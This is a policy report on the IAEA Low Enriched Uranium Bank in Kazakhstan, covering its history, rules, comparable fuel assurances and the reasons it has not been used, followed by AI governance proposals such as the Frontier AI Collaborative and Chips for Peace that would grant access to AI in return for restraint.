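# The IAEA Low Enriched Uranium Bank as a model for assured access to AI and compute

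## How the IAEA fuel bank was founded and how it works

The IAEA Low Enriched Uranium Bank (LEU Bank) is a reserve of reactor-grade uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Öskemen, formerly Ust-Kamenogorsk, in eastern Kazakhstan. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, owns the uranium and holds it for member states whose normal supply has failed. Donors paid for the reserve in the hope that states sure of their fuel would have less reason to build enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs. The bank has been open since October 2019, and no state has drawn on it. Writers on AI governance cite it as a precedent for guaranteeing states access to AI systems or to compute, the computing power that trains and runs them.

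### Why enrichment is the sensitive step

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors. Enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to about 5% or less. Uranium enriched to less than 20% counts as low-enriched uranium (LEU), and weapons typically use around 90%.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90% for a bomb is done by the time it reaches 5%, the level suitable for a power station. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. To make those seven 5% of the total, a plant has to remove some 860 of the other atoms. To make them 90%, it has to remove only about 130 more. Real plants also lose some uranium-235 in their waste, which changes these figures but not the conclusion. According to Harvey, in *From Theory to Reality*, one plant can produce either material with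 relatively small modifications.

Inspections reduce this risk but don't remove it. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA verifies that all of a state's nuclear material stays in peaceful use. But Corey Hinderstein of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation, argued in Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* that a state may acquire enrichment technology with no bad purpose and a later government may misuse it.

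International law does not forbid such plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, all parties except five recognised nuclear powers renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards. In return, Article IV protects their "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The article does not mention enrichment by name, but many states without plants read it as covering the whole fuel cycle. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Yudin, 2011) records that some of these states saw supply guarantees as an attempt to take the right away, set up a cartel of suppliers, and add another layer of discrimination to a treaty that already divides states into two classes.

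The idea of a common stock of fuel is older than the treaty. Rauf (2015), who coordinated the IAEA's work on fuel assurances from 2003 to 2012, traces it to President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which he proposed an international bank of fissionable material. Governments studied several multilateral schemes in the 1970s and 1980s but adopted none. In October 2003 the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, revived the idea, calling for a new framework that would give states assured access to reactor technology and fuel while limiting the spread of enrichment and of plutonium separation, the other route to bomb material.

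Supply guarantees were central to this because any state could cite the risk of losing its foreign supply as a reason to build its own enrichment plant. Most states with nuclear power buy enriched uranium abroad, and a foreign government can stop a delivery for political reasons. Whether a state sincerely fears this or uses it as a pretext, a credible guarantee weakens its argument without affecting its legal right to enrich. Around a dozen proposals followed ElBaradei's call. In June 2007 he proposed a layered system to the IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35-state body that approves such projects. States would rely first on commercial trade, then on commitments by suppliers, and finally on a reserve of enriched uranium.

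### From the 2006 offer to the 2019 deliveries

In September 2006, at an IAEA conference in Vienna, NTI made the offer that led to the bank. It pledged $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a stockpile that the agency would own and manage. The pledge depended on the IAEA approving the stockpile and on one or more member states adding $100 million in cash or the equivalent in uranium. NTI left the location, structure and rules of access to the agency and its members. It set a two-year deadline, then extended it by a year three times because the Board could not agree.

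The funding came before the agreement. Kuwait's pledge in March 2009 completed the $100 million. The European Union had promised up to €25 million. Its diplomatic service, the EEAS, later reported in *The EU co-funded Low Enriched Uranium Bank becomes operational* (2019) that the actual contribution was more than €24 million, including €20 million for the uranium. Kazakhstan provided the site and a small sum, according to a summary by Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA.

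| Donor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Nuclear Threat Initiative (Warren Buffett) | $50 million |
| United States | $49.5 million |
| European Union | just over €24 million |
| Kuwait | $10 million |
| United Arab Emirates | $10 million |
| Norway | $5 million |
| Kazakhstan | $400,000, plus the costs of hosting |

The suspicion about Article IV held up the Board. Some early fuel-bank proposals would have required recipients to give up enrichment, and many developing countries objected. The bank's sponsors won the Board's approval by dropping this requirement. Under the plan that reached the Board in November 2010, a state could receive uranium from the bank and still establish or expand its own fuel cycle. The Board approved the plan on 3 December 2010 with 28 votes in favour and none against. Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstained, and Pakistan was absent.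 An American official told Horner that the United States had voted for it mainly out of concern about proliferation, while other governments wanted an insurance policy.

In 2009 Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, expressed interest in hosting the bank, and in July 2011 it made a formal offer. Talks on a host agreement then took nearly three and a half years, which Rauf blames on inexperience on both sides and on the IAEA's demands. Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed the agreement on 27 August 2015, and it entered into force on 31 January 2017.

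The IAEA's *Accord entre l’Agence internationale de l’énergie atomique et le gouvernement de la République du Kazakhstan* (2017), the French edition of the agreement, divides responsibilities between the agency and Kazakhstan. The IAEA has legal possession and control of the uranium, and Kazakhstan may not search, requisition, confiscate or expropriate it. Kazakh law otherwise applies at the site, and Kazakh authorities are responsible for safety and security. Entry requires the Director General's consent, except for regulatory inspections, the operator's contractual duties and emergencies. The IAEA pays for the uranium, its transport and a storage fee of one euro a year, while Kazakhstan pays for electricity, heating and local staff.

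In August 2017 the IAEA's Director General, Yukiya Amano, and Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, opened the storage building, which was still empty. The IAEA signed purchase contracts with the French company Orano and the Kazakh company Kazatomprom only in November 2018. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reports in *Final shipment of LEU arrived at the IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan* that 32 cylinders arrived from Orano on 17 October 2019 and 28 from Kazatomprom on 10 December.

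The IAEA (2019) called the bank "operational" when the first delivery of uranium arrived in October 2019, bringing it to a little over half its full stock. The stock was complete that December. Sources that call the bank operational from 2017 are repeating a forecast or referring to the building.

The host agreement runs for ten years, so its first term ends in January 2027. It renews automatically for another ten years unless either party gives written notice at least a year before expiry. That deadline passed in January 2026, and neither party has announced giving notice, so the agreement should continue until January 2037. The bank was still operating in September 2025, when an IAEA team reviewed its safety and physical security, as the Ulba Metallurgical Plant reported in *Mission complete* (2025). Donors' contributions cover the bank's estimated costs until 2036, according to Jawerth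 in *Fully Stocked and Operational*.

### One withdrawal, step by step

Suppose a state has a single 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor, the most common type, and no enrichment plant. A year before the next refuelling, its fuel supplier's government blocks exports because of a political quarrel.

Under the IAEA's published criteria, a state requesting LEU from the bank must show that exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant and that it cannot obtain LEU on the market, from another government or by any other means. When ElBaradei put the plan to the Board in 2009, he excluded disruptions with commercial, technical or non-proliferation causes. A state would therefore not qualify if its supplier stopped deliveries over an unpaid bill or because the state had broken its safeguards obligations. It also would not qualify because of a high price if someone was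 still willing to sell.

The state must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. The IAEA's latest annual safeguards report must have concluded that the state diverted no declared nuclear material, and the Board must not be considering any question about the state's safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan do not qualify because their agreements cover only particular facilities. The state does not need an Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. It can also have an enrichment plant or keep the option of building one.

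The Director General decides whether the request meets the criteria and keeps the Board informed. The Board does not vote on each case, which protects an applicant from a hostile majority. Harvey notes that a state at odds with the agency, such as Iran, may still doubt that the Director General is neutral.

If the IAEA approves the request, the state signs a supply agreement and pays before any uranium is shipped. The price is the full cost of restocking the bank, as World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements*. The guarantee covers only availability. In 2015 Rauf expected the bank's entire stock, with cylinders and transport packaging, to cost at least $130 million. At that price, a third of the stock, enough for one refuelling, would cost a little over $40 million.

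The supply agreement also requires the state to use the uranium only to make fuel for the plant that lost its supply. The state may not enrich the uranium further, transfer it or re-export it without the IAEA's agreement. The same control extends to the spent fuel and any plutonium in it, which the state may store or reprocess only on terms and at facilities that the IAEA accepts. The agreement forbids military use and requires the state to follow IAEA standards for safety and physical protection.

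Rauf considers these conditions stricter than any national export control, while Harvey describes them as very basic norms. Harvey's description fits the requirements for buying the uranium, which add little to what the Non-Proliferation Treaty already demands of nearly every state. Rauf's fits the controls on the uranium after delivery, which are extensive and last as long as the material does.

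The Board approved the bank's model supply agreement on 3 December 2010, when it adopted the proposal of 26 November 2010 to which the agreement was attached. *IAEA Fuel Bank* (Lewis, 2011) lists both documents with their dates. Rauf mistakenly dates the approval to December 2009, probably by confusing the agreement with a similar one for Russia's separate reserve at Angarsk, which the Board approved in November 2009 (Arms Control Today, *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*).

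According to Rauf, the recipient takes ownership at the Ulba plant and is responsible for the cargo from there. This protects the IAEA, which could not afford the liability for a nuclear accident in transit. Exporting the uranium takes time because the IAEA must send Kazakhstan a list of any property for export at least 90 days ahead, and details of the route and border crossing at least 30 days ahead.

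Kazakhstan has no access to the open sea, so the cylinders then have to cross another country. The current route runs several thousand kilometres by rail through Russia to St Petersburg. The IAEA signed a transit agreement with Russia in June 2015 and a transport contract covering both directions with the Russian company Tenex in 2018, as World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank*. The IAEA also has a transit agreement with China, but all sixty cylinders came through Russia. Orano's took more than four weeks to travel by ship from France to a Russian port and then by train to Kazakhstan. Kazatomprom's came by train from a Russian enrichment plant.

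Rauf describes the Russian agreement as protecting uranium that belongs to the IAEA from interference, restrictions and taxes. If ownership passes to the recipient at Ulba, the outbound cargo no longer belongs to the IAEA. Whether it is still protected depends on the detailed terms of transit, which no withdrawal has tested.

The uranium a state receives at the port must still be made into fuel. The bank stores it as uranium hexafluoride, a waxy solid kept in steel cylinders. A fabrication plant must convert it to a form such as uranium oxide and shape it for the particular reactor. The bank's rules do not guarantee that service. A state that had lost its fabricator as well as its supply of enriched uranium could not use the cylinders until it found another company able to make fuel for its reactor.

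### The dispute over consent rights

Uranium often crosses several borders before it reaches a reactor, and the states along the way may attach conditions to it, which traders call "flags". A common flag is a consent right, which lets a supplier state approve or refuse later transfers.

A consent right could defeat the purpose of a fuel bank. If a government sold uranium to the IAEA and kept its right of consent, it could later cut off a customer for political reasons, then block the bank from supplying that customer. As early as 2006, the IAEA's legal adviser, Johan Rautenbach, listed consent rights among the matters that any supply arrangement would have to address.

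ElBaradei's answer in 2009 was to buy the uranium by open tender, and only from sellers who would attach no conditions that conflicted with the bank's purpose. Some supplier states later argued that the IAEA would have to respect the obligations attached to the material, including prior consent. The agency's secretariat refused to accept this, pointing out that Russia had already given the IAEA authority to pass on uranium from the Angarsk reserve.

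The wording the Board approved in 2010 left some room for both positions. Under the model supply agreement, the uranium is subject to whatever conditions the IAEA needs to meet its obligations to the states that produced or processed it. A supplier could read that clause as giving it a veto. But Rauf cites an internal note of February 2012 in which the secretariat undertook to interpret any supplier's condition in line with the IAEA's own statute, so that every eligible state could receive uranium. In 2015 he was still urging suppliers to drop their demands. He also advised the agency to buy directly from governments because he doubted that companies could deliver uranium free of flags.

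The IAEA bought the uranium from two companies, Orano and Kazatomprom. Its public accounts of the purchase cover the sellers, quantities and routes but not consent rights, so the public record does not show how the contracts of November 2018 settled the dispute. The sellers probably met the agency's terms, because the secretariat had held to them for years and then went ahead with the purchase, but this is an inference from policy. Orano is French, and Kazatomprom supplied Kazakh uranium from a Russian enrichment plant, so the French, Kazakh and Russian governments all have possible grounds for claiming consent rights. A state that wants to rely on the bank cannot confirm from published documents that none of them holds such rights.

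### How far 90 tonnes goes

The bank's 90 tonnes, measured as uranium, fill sixty standard 30B cylinders, so each holds about 1.5 tonnes. Rauf's article gives a cylinder's capacity as about 62 kilograms, which cannot be right because sixty cylinders of that size would hold less than four tonnes.

The IAEA says the stock is enough for one full core of a 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor or three reloads, a reload being the fresh fuel added at one refuelling. That makes about 30 tonnes per reload, but the agency also described Orano's 32 cylinders, about 48 tonnes, as typically enough for one reload, so the figures are rough. Reactors differ in how much uranium they need and how enriched it must be. Rauf outlined a stock at three enrichment levels, 4.95%, 3.2% and 1.6%, to suit as many designs as possible. The host agreement sets only a ceiling of 4.95%.

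In 2015 the market supplied more than 380 reloads to 438 reactors, so the bank's three reloads come to about 0.8% of a year's supply. The bank's designers wanted it small, partly to avoid disturbing commercial trade, and meant it for small customers. An American official told Horner that the bank was for countries "just starting out" and that India's programme was far beyond that stage.

For the state with one reactor, three reloads would provide enough fuel for several years, long enough to find another supplier or settle the dispute. The guarantee is weaker if several states lose their supply together, as they might if they all bought from the same country, because the first few reloads would empty the bank. The recipients' payments would cover replacement uranium, but it would take time to arrive. When the IAEA first stocked the bank, the first delivery came eleven months after the contracts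 were signed.

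## Other fuel guarantees and why the IAEA bank has not been drawn on

Three other fuel assurances took effect within nine months of the Board's vote for the LEU Bank in December 2010: a Russian reserve at Angarsk in Siberia, a British scheme that protects existing supply contracts, and an American reserve. They differ from the LEU Bank mainly in who owns the uranium and who can refuse to release it.

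### The Angarsk reserve

Russia proposed the reserve in June 2007. It consists of 120 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride enriched to between 2% and 4.95%, with at least a third at 4.95%. Fluorine makes up about a third of the compound's weight, so the reserve contains some 80 tonnes of uranium, slightly less than the LEU Bank holds. Anton Khlopkov, a Russian specialist writing in Yudin's volume, put its value at $300 million in early 2011. Russia owns the uranium and pays for storage, safeguards and transport to the port. Setting up the store cost only about $1 million because Angarsk already had an enrichment plant.

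A state that has lost its supply applies to the IAEA's Director General, who checks whether the state meets criteria much like the LEU Bank's. The state then signs a supply agreement and pays in advance. The Director General notifies Russia, which has undertaken to issue the necessary licences and deliver the uranium to St Petersburg. Neither the Board nor Russia votes on the request. At the port, ownership passes to the IAEA and then almost immediately to the recipient. The price is the average market price for the month before the request, and the IAEA says the proceeds go towards refilling the reserve.

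The Director General can therefore order a delivery but depends on Russia to carry it out. Until the uranium reaches the port, Russia owns it and stores it on Russian territory, so a Russian government willing to break its agreement could keep it. The IAEA has a stronger position at Öskemen, where it owns the stock.

The Board approved the Russian plan on 27 November 2009 by 23 votes to eight, with three abstentions. The agreement entered into force on 29 January 2011. Neither Russia nor the IAEA has announced a delivery under it.

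### The British and American guarantees

The British guarantee relies on a government's promise, not a stockpile. Under the model agreement in the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011), a supplier's government promises not to interrupt a particular commercial enrichment contract, and the IAEA signs as a third party. The promise lasts up to three years. The IAEA's *Nuclear fuel assurance* also describes a stand-by version, in which a supplier in another country takes over if non-commercial reasons prevent the first from delivering.

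The exceptions are wide. The supplier's government may suspend the export licence if its international obligations or its published export standards require it. The agreement does not fix those standards at the date of signature, so a government that passed a new sanctions law could apparently stop deliveries without breaking its promise. It could then ask for the return of uranium already supplied.

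The Board approved the scheme on 10 March 2011 with 26 votes in favour and eight abstentions, according to AFP's *UN atomic watchdog approves nuclear fuel assurance proposal* (2011). The IAEA's description of the scheme does not mention any agreement that governments have signed under it.

The American Assured Fuel Supply is a physical reserve under national control. The United States made it by diluting 17.4 tonnes of surplus weapons-grade and other highly enriched uranium. The Federal Register notice (2011) puts the reserve at about 230 tonnes of LEU, enough for six reloads. A foreign reactor operator can buy only through an American company, which needs an export licence. A Department of Energy committee reviews each request, the State Department must agree to any foreign sale, and the Secretary of Energy decides. Domestic reactors can also use the reserve. The department has accepted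 applications since 2011, and American law now directs it to expand the reserve, according to PolicyRisk's *U.S. Nuclear Fuel Security Initiative*.

| Assurance | What backs it | Owner of the uranium | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEU Bank | 90 tonnes of uranium | IAEA | IAEA Director General |
| Angarsk reserve | about 80 tonnes of uranium | Russia | IAEA Director General |
| British guarantee | a promise not to stop exports | commercial supplier | supplier's government, within the agreement |
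| American Assured Fuel Supply | about 230 tonnes of LEU | United States | US Secretary of Energy |

All three physical reserves hold uranium hexafluoride, so a recipient of any of them still needs a company to make the fuel.

### Offers that required states to give up enrichment

None of these four schemes, in its final form, requires a state to renounce enrichment, though several earlier offers did. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules, refuse enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state without a working plant. Under his proposal, states that gave up such plants would get reliable access to fuel. The group did not adopt the ban, but in 2011 it agreed on criteria for judging such exports.

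In June 2006 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed a joint mechanism for reliable access to fuel. Khlopkov lists this plan and the American reserve, as first announced in 2005, among the offers that restricted a participant's right to develop enrichment. The six-supplier plan never came into operation. The American reserve did, but under the 2011 notice foreign users need only have "good nonproliferation credentials", which the notice does not define.

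Two other projects also dropped the condition that participants forgo enrichment. Bush's Global Nuclear Energy Partnership began as an offer of fuel services to states that did not enrich uranium themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* notes that the partnership's later statement of principles did not require participants to forgo anything. Russia also runs an International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk, separate from the reserve, in which foreign states can buy shares that entitle them to enrichment services but not to the technology. The draft agreement admitted only states without enrichment plants. Argentina, Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, South Africa and Ukraine indicated that they would not give up the option to enrich, and Russia removed the clause shortly before signing. The final text instead gives priority to states that do not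 enrich.

The exception is the nuclear cooperation agreement that the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) signed in 2009. It remains in force and forbids the UAE from enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel on its territory. But the UAE received far more than a promise of backup fuel. The agreement allowed it to import American nuclear technology and material, and it later built four South Korean reactors. The UAE also gained the right to ask for new terms if Washington gave a neighbour a better deal. It had already announced in 2008 that it would not enrich, and the agreement made that policy binding.

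States dropped the condition that recipients forgo enrichment whenever they had to agree on a multilateral offer together, while one bilateral deal kept it. A single state with little interest in enrichment could give up the option in return for substantial benefits, but a group that included Brazil, South Africa and Canada would not accept the same condition for everyone.

### The objections of 2009 and 2010

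In June 2009 developing states on the Board stalled ElBaradei's request for a detailed plan for a fuel bank. They would not support anything that endangered their right to their own fuel cycle, and India reportedly led the opposition, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Enthusiasm for Nuclear Fuel Bank Runs on Empty* (2009). India has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had no Article IV right of its own to defend.

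Opponents feared that suppliers would come to expect states to rely on a fuel bank that was meant to be voluntary. Suppliers could first ask why any state still needed an enrichment plant, and later demand that it give up its right to enrich uranium. The Non-Aligned states, a large bloc of mainly African, Asian and South American countries, had said in May 2009 that they rejected attempts to discourage peaceful nuclear activities by calling them "sensitive".

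They also objected to a two-class system. In *Equal Opportunity*, published in Arms Control Today, Lawrence Scheinman, who advised ElBaradei's expert group on the fuel cycle, set out the argument that the treaty already divides states over nuclear weapons, and that limits on enrichment would also divide those that may make fuel from those that must buy it. Members of the expert group warned that an arrangement seen as unfair could unravel the whole non-proliferation regime. They believed any limit on technology had to apply to every state.

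The eligibility rules can also subject access to political conditions. The Board does not vote on withdrawals, but it can hold up a state's access to either IAEA-controlled reserve by taking up a question about that state's safeguards.

The sponsors replied that nothing in the schemes limited anyone's rights. The LEU Bank plan states that national rights "shall remain intact", and the Angarsk resolution contains a similar assurance. The IAEA's secretariat pointed out that the Board itself had long applied the word "sensitive" to enrichment and reprocessing.

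This answers the legal objection but not the political one. Harvey writes in *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk* that the wary states were "not mistaken" about the promoters' main aim, which was to keep the number of national enrichment plants low. Because the promoters could not get such plants banned, they hoped to make the alternative attractive.

The votes suggest that the assurances reduced opposition but did not turn opponents into supporters. Of the eight states that voted against Angarsk, Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained on the LEU Bank a year later. Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board, and Pakistan was absent. India, which had abstained on Angarsk, supported the LEU Bank and said it wanted to take part in such schemes as a supplier. A European diplomat told Horner that the Board's new membership and American lobbying had also helped.

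### Why no state has requested uranium

The Ulba plant says no one has requested uranium from the bank since it became fully stocked in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The IAEA has not announced any requests either.

The best explanation is that the market has worked. The Board noted in 2009 that the market already provided assurance of supply, and for this reason Harvey predicted in 2010 that few states, if any, might join the Angarsk scheme. Four companies hold more than 99% of the world's enrichment capacity, but they are based in Russia, China and Western Europe, so a state that quarrels with one supplier's government may still be able to buy from a supplier in a rival country.

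Long contracts and stockpiles give buyers time to find another supplier. Utilities commonly order enrichment years ahead, LEU can be stored in its cylinders for many years, and reactors run for a year or more between refuellings. A political dispute can therefore last months before a power station risks shutting down. The LEU Bank's rules also require a state to try every other source before drawing on the bank.

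Strict eligibility rules explain less of the bank's disuse. The safeguards rules exclude a handful of states, but most non-nuclear-weapon states with reactors meet them. A bigger reason is that all the conditions for using the bank would rarely hold at once. A speaker quoted in World Nuclear News' *Go-ahead for nuclear fuel reserve* complained that nobody had explained when governments would deny fuel to a state that was meeting its commitments and then supply it through the IAEA. One government might cut off a state while the IAEA supplied it with uranium from elsewhere. But if every supplier refuses a state, they probably doubt its nuclear programme, and those doubts may well disqualify it from the bank too. The bank is therefore useful mainly to a state with a clean record that has been cut off by one supplier and cannot get fuel from another in time.

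The bank is less useful in some of the most likely cases because it does not cover fuel fabrication. Several European countries run Russian-designed reactors that long depended on Russian-made fuel assemblies. When they looked for alternatives after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they needed companies such as Westinghouse that could make assemblies to fit. The bank's uranium hexafluoride would not have solved that problem. Britain suggested in its proposal that its model could later cover fabrication, but the Board approved it only for enrichment services and LEU.

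The bank's small size would discourage a country with many reactors, but not the newcomers it was designed for, so size alone cannot explain why none of them has applied.

### The break with Russian suppliers

The shift away from Russian uranium after 2022 was the largest disruption to the enrichment market since the bank opened. Russia has about 40% of the world's enrichment capacity. In 2024 it still supplied about 20% of the enrichment that American reactors needed, according to *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. A US law signed in May 2024 banned imports of Russian LEU from that August until 2040.

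The US ban on Russian uranium imports did not meet the bank's conditions. The bank serves states whose supply others have interrupted, but the United States chose to stop buying. The United States is also ineligible because, as a recognised nuclear power, it has no comprehensive safeguards agreement. It also did not run out of fuel. Companies that could not find another source could apply for waivers to import Russian uranium until the end of 2027, and the Department of Energy granted waivers to the American supplier Centrus.

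The amounts also far exceeded the bank's capacity. American reactors use about 2,000 tonnes of enriched uranium a year, and the ban covers roughly 400 tonnes. The bank's 90 tonnes would replace those Russian imports for less than three months, or supply the whole American fleet for about sixteen days.

Governments and companies responded by building capacity. Urenco, a European enrichment company, had expanded its plant in New Mexico by 15% by September 2025 and plans to double its Dutch plant by 2030. In January 2026 the Department of Energy awarded the American subsidiary of the French company Orano $900 million towards a new enrichment plant in the United States. Sobalvarro (2025) also points to further production at an American centrifuge plant and to cooperation within the Sapporo 5 (Canada, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). American enrichment is still unlikely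 to be able to replace the Russian supply by 2028, according to a 2025 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study cited by GAO.

The episode offered small eligible states some reassurance, because even a break with the largest supplier left time to find others. It also showed the weakness of a guarantee that relies on fuel or a plant in a supplier's territory. Ukraine had bought 10% of the enrichment centre at Angarsk, which entitled it to a guaranteed share of services at a plant in Russia, which later invaded it. The LEU Bank is less exposed but still partly depends on Russia, because a state that Russia had cut off would have to bring its cylinders out through Russia or use the untried route through China.

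### Whether non-use means failure

The bank's planners expected it to go unused most of the time. An IAEA memo described it as "designed to be used rarely", and the Department of Energy's *The American Assured Fuel Supply Program* anticipates at most one application a year to the American reserve. Even unused, the bank could prevent the emergencies that would lead to withdrawals, because a government has less to gain from cutting off a customer that can turn to the IAEA.

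But an unnecessary reserve would also go unused. People show that they value ordinary insurance by paying premiums. Eligible states pay nothing to the LEU Bank unless they withdraw uranium, so the lack of withdrawals reveals little about whether they rely on it. The contributions from Kuwait and the UAE are some evidence that potential users valued the idea, although both governments also had diplomatic reasons to contribute.

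A better test is whether the bank has persuaded any state not to enrich. No government is publicly known to have made that decision because of the bank. The UAE committed not to enrich before the IAEA Board had approved the bank. Khlopkov observes that most newcomers to nuclear power have neither the technology nor the economic need for their own enrichment plant. They would probably have bought fuel abroad anyway. The bank may have influenced a decision without any public record of it, but there is no documented case to weigh against its cost.

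The bank has not failed as insurance, because no eligible state is known to have needed it and gone without. Its contribution to non-proliferation remains unproven.

### Iran

Iran is the hardest case for the theory behind the bank. *Kazakhstan's Nuclear Fuel Bank* (Bleek, 2015) points out that Iran justified building up enrichment partly by the risk that others would deny it fuel. The complaint had some basis, since Iran invested in Eurodif, a multinational enrichment company in France, in the 1970s but never received enriched uranium from it after the 1979 revolution. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's only operating nuclear power station, at Bushehr, yet Iran continued to enrich.

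The bank could not have changed this directly. Iran's safeguards violations made it ineligible, and Harvey doubted in 2010 that a fuel reserve would persuade Iran to abandon its costly, dispersed and fortified plants. A supply guarantee can ease a government's fear of losing fuel, but it offers little to one that also wants enrichment for national prestige, bargaining power or the option of a weapon.

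In 2015, when Iran agreed with six powers to reduce its stock of LEU, Rauf suggested that Iran donate the surplus to the bank or sell it at a discount. Angarsk would store it until the Kazakh site was ready. The IAEA instead bought the bank's entire stock commercially.

In 2026 Kazakhstan became a possible destination for far more sensitive material. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026), the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said in May that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev was open to taking Iran's highly enriched uranium if Iran and the United States reached a nuclear deal. BSS's *Kazakhstan offers to take Iran's uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026) reported that the stockpile, an estimated 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, was central to talks on extending a ceasefire between the two countries.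 On 17 June RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* still described the stockpile's fate as a question for the negotiators. No transfer to Kazakhstan has been reported since.

Such a transfer would be separate from the LEU Bank, even though both would involve Kazakhstan and the IAEA. The bank supplies reactor-grade uranium to states that need it, while the proposal would remove near-weapons-grade uranium from a state that others do not trust with it. Because the bank's host agreement limits its stock to 4.95% enrichment, Iran's uranium would have to be diluted before it could enter. Mixing all 440 kilograms with natural uranium would produce about six tonnes at that level, roughly a fifth of one reload.

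## Proposals to offer access to AI and compute in return for restraint

Most of the nuclear fuel schemes dropped the demand that recipients give up enrichment. Several writers on AI governance have since proposed a similar exchange, in which states would receive AI systems or chips in return for restraint. Under most of these proposals, a state would have to regulate frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, but could still build them. A few would require the state to stop building them.

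### The Frontier AI Collaborative

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, wrote *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). The paper outlines four international bodies: a scientific panel, a standards organisation, a safety research project and a "Frontier AI Collaborative". The Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies that buys or develops advanced AI and gives its members access to it.

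The Collaborative's first purpose would be to bring AI to people whom the market serves badly. Companies may neglect these people's languages and needs, charge too much, or refuse local developers the deep access to models that they need. The Collaborative could fund suitable systems, set fairer prices, and pay for training and infrastructure. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) later raised the same concern, warning that AI's present course could exclude billions of people from its benefits.

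But Ho and colleagues doubt that access is the main obstacle. Many countries also lack the education, infrastructure and local businesses to make use of AI. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet connection, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), and in Sub-Saharan Africa only 37% of people were online in 2023. Funding the Collaborative might therefore do less for development than funding other programmes.

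The second purpose, which Ho and colleagues call more speculative, is to give states a legitimate route to powerful AI. A government could gain membership by accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI. A neutral coalition with strong AI might also make a race between the great powers less intense, because each would lose less by falling behind. Members could use the shared systems for defence, for example to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure.

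A system capable of these tasks could also do serious harm. Wider use makes it easier to imitate a model from its outputs or to steal its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Ho and colleagues suggest that the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admit only those that have joined a governance regime. They leave open whether any system could be both powerful enough to improve international stability and safe enough to share.

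The fuel bank has almost no part in this design. It appears in one footnote and one sentence as an example of a body that holds powerful technology, alongside the Atomic Development Authority, a plan from after the Second World War that was never carried out. Ho and colleagues cite Rauf's 2015 article on the bank but borrow none of its rules. Their Collaborative has no reserve, no test for whether a state's normal supply has failed and no procedure for releasing anything. It is much more like Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for low-income countries and is mentioned in the same footnote and sentence.

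Ho and colleagues separately discuss access as a reward for joining the standards organisation. They suggest that governments could make access to AI technology or computing resources conditional on participation. Governments could also refuse AI imports from states that the organisation had not certified, much as countries close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without certification from the UN's civil aviation agency. A participating state would accept common standards and perhaps monitoring, but it could go on developing frontier AI. Ho and colleagues do not settle who could withdraw its access, and they offer no guarantee that the access would last.

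### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, worked the exchange out more fully. The name recalls Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. The United States and its democratic allies would lead the scheme, and most states willing to accept its terms could join. Members would make three commitments:

- to regulate frontier AI within their borders so as to prevent catastrophes
- to share the benefits of safe frontier AI, especially with states that would otherwise miss out
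- to stop non-members from undermining the other two commitments, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing

Members would have to accept regulation but could still build frontier models. If tests found a dangerous capability, common rules would determine whether and how the developer could release the model. If tests found none, national policy would apply. An international organisation would issue standards, members would write them into their own law, and outside experts and fellow members would check the results.

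A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and loss of access to frontier hardware and software. The threat has some weight because few companies make the hardware. In 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC produced about 90% of advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML could build the lithography machines needed to make them.

The shared benefits could take the form of subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, support for domestic skills, or cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to choose among these and help write the commitments from the start. The offer would have to be generous, because some people in the Global South feel that the IAEA's assistance programmes delivered less than promised, and China may offer technology with fewer conditions. States that gain most from AI would have a duty to contribute, so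 members would receive more than permission to buy. But without a fixed amount or delivery date, this duty would not guarantee supply.

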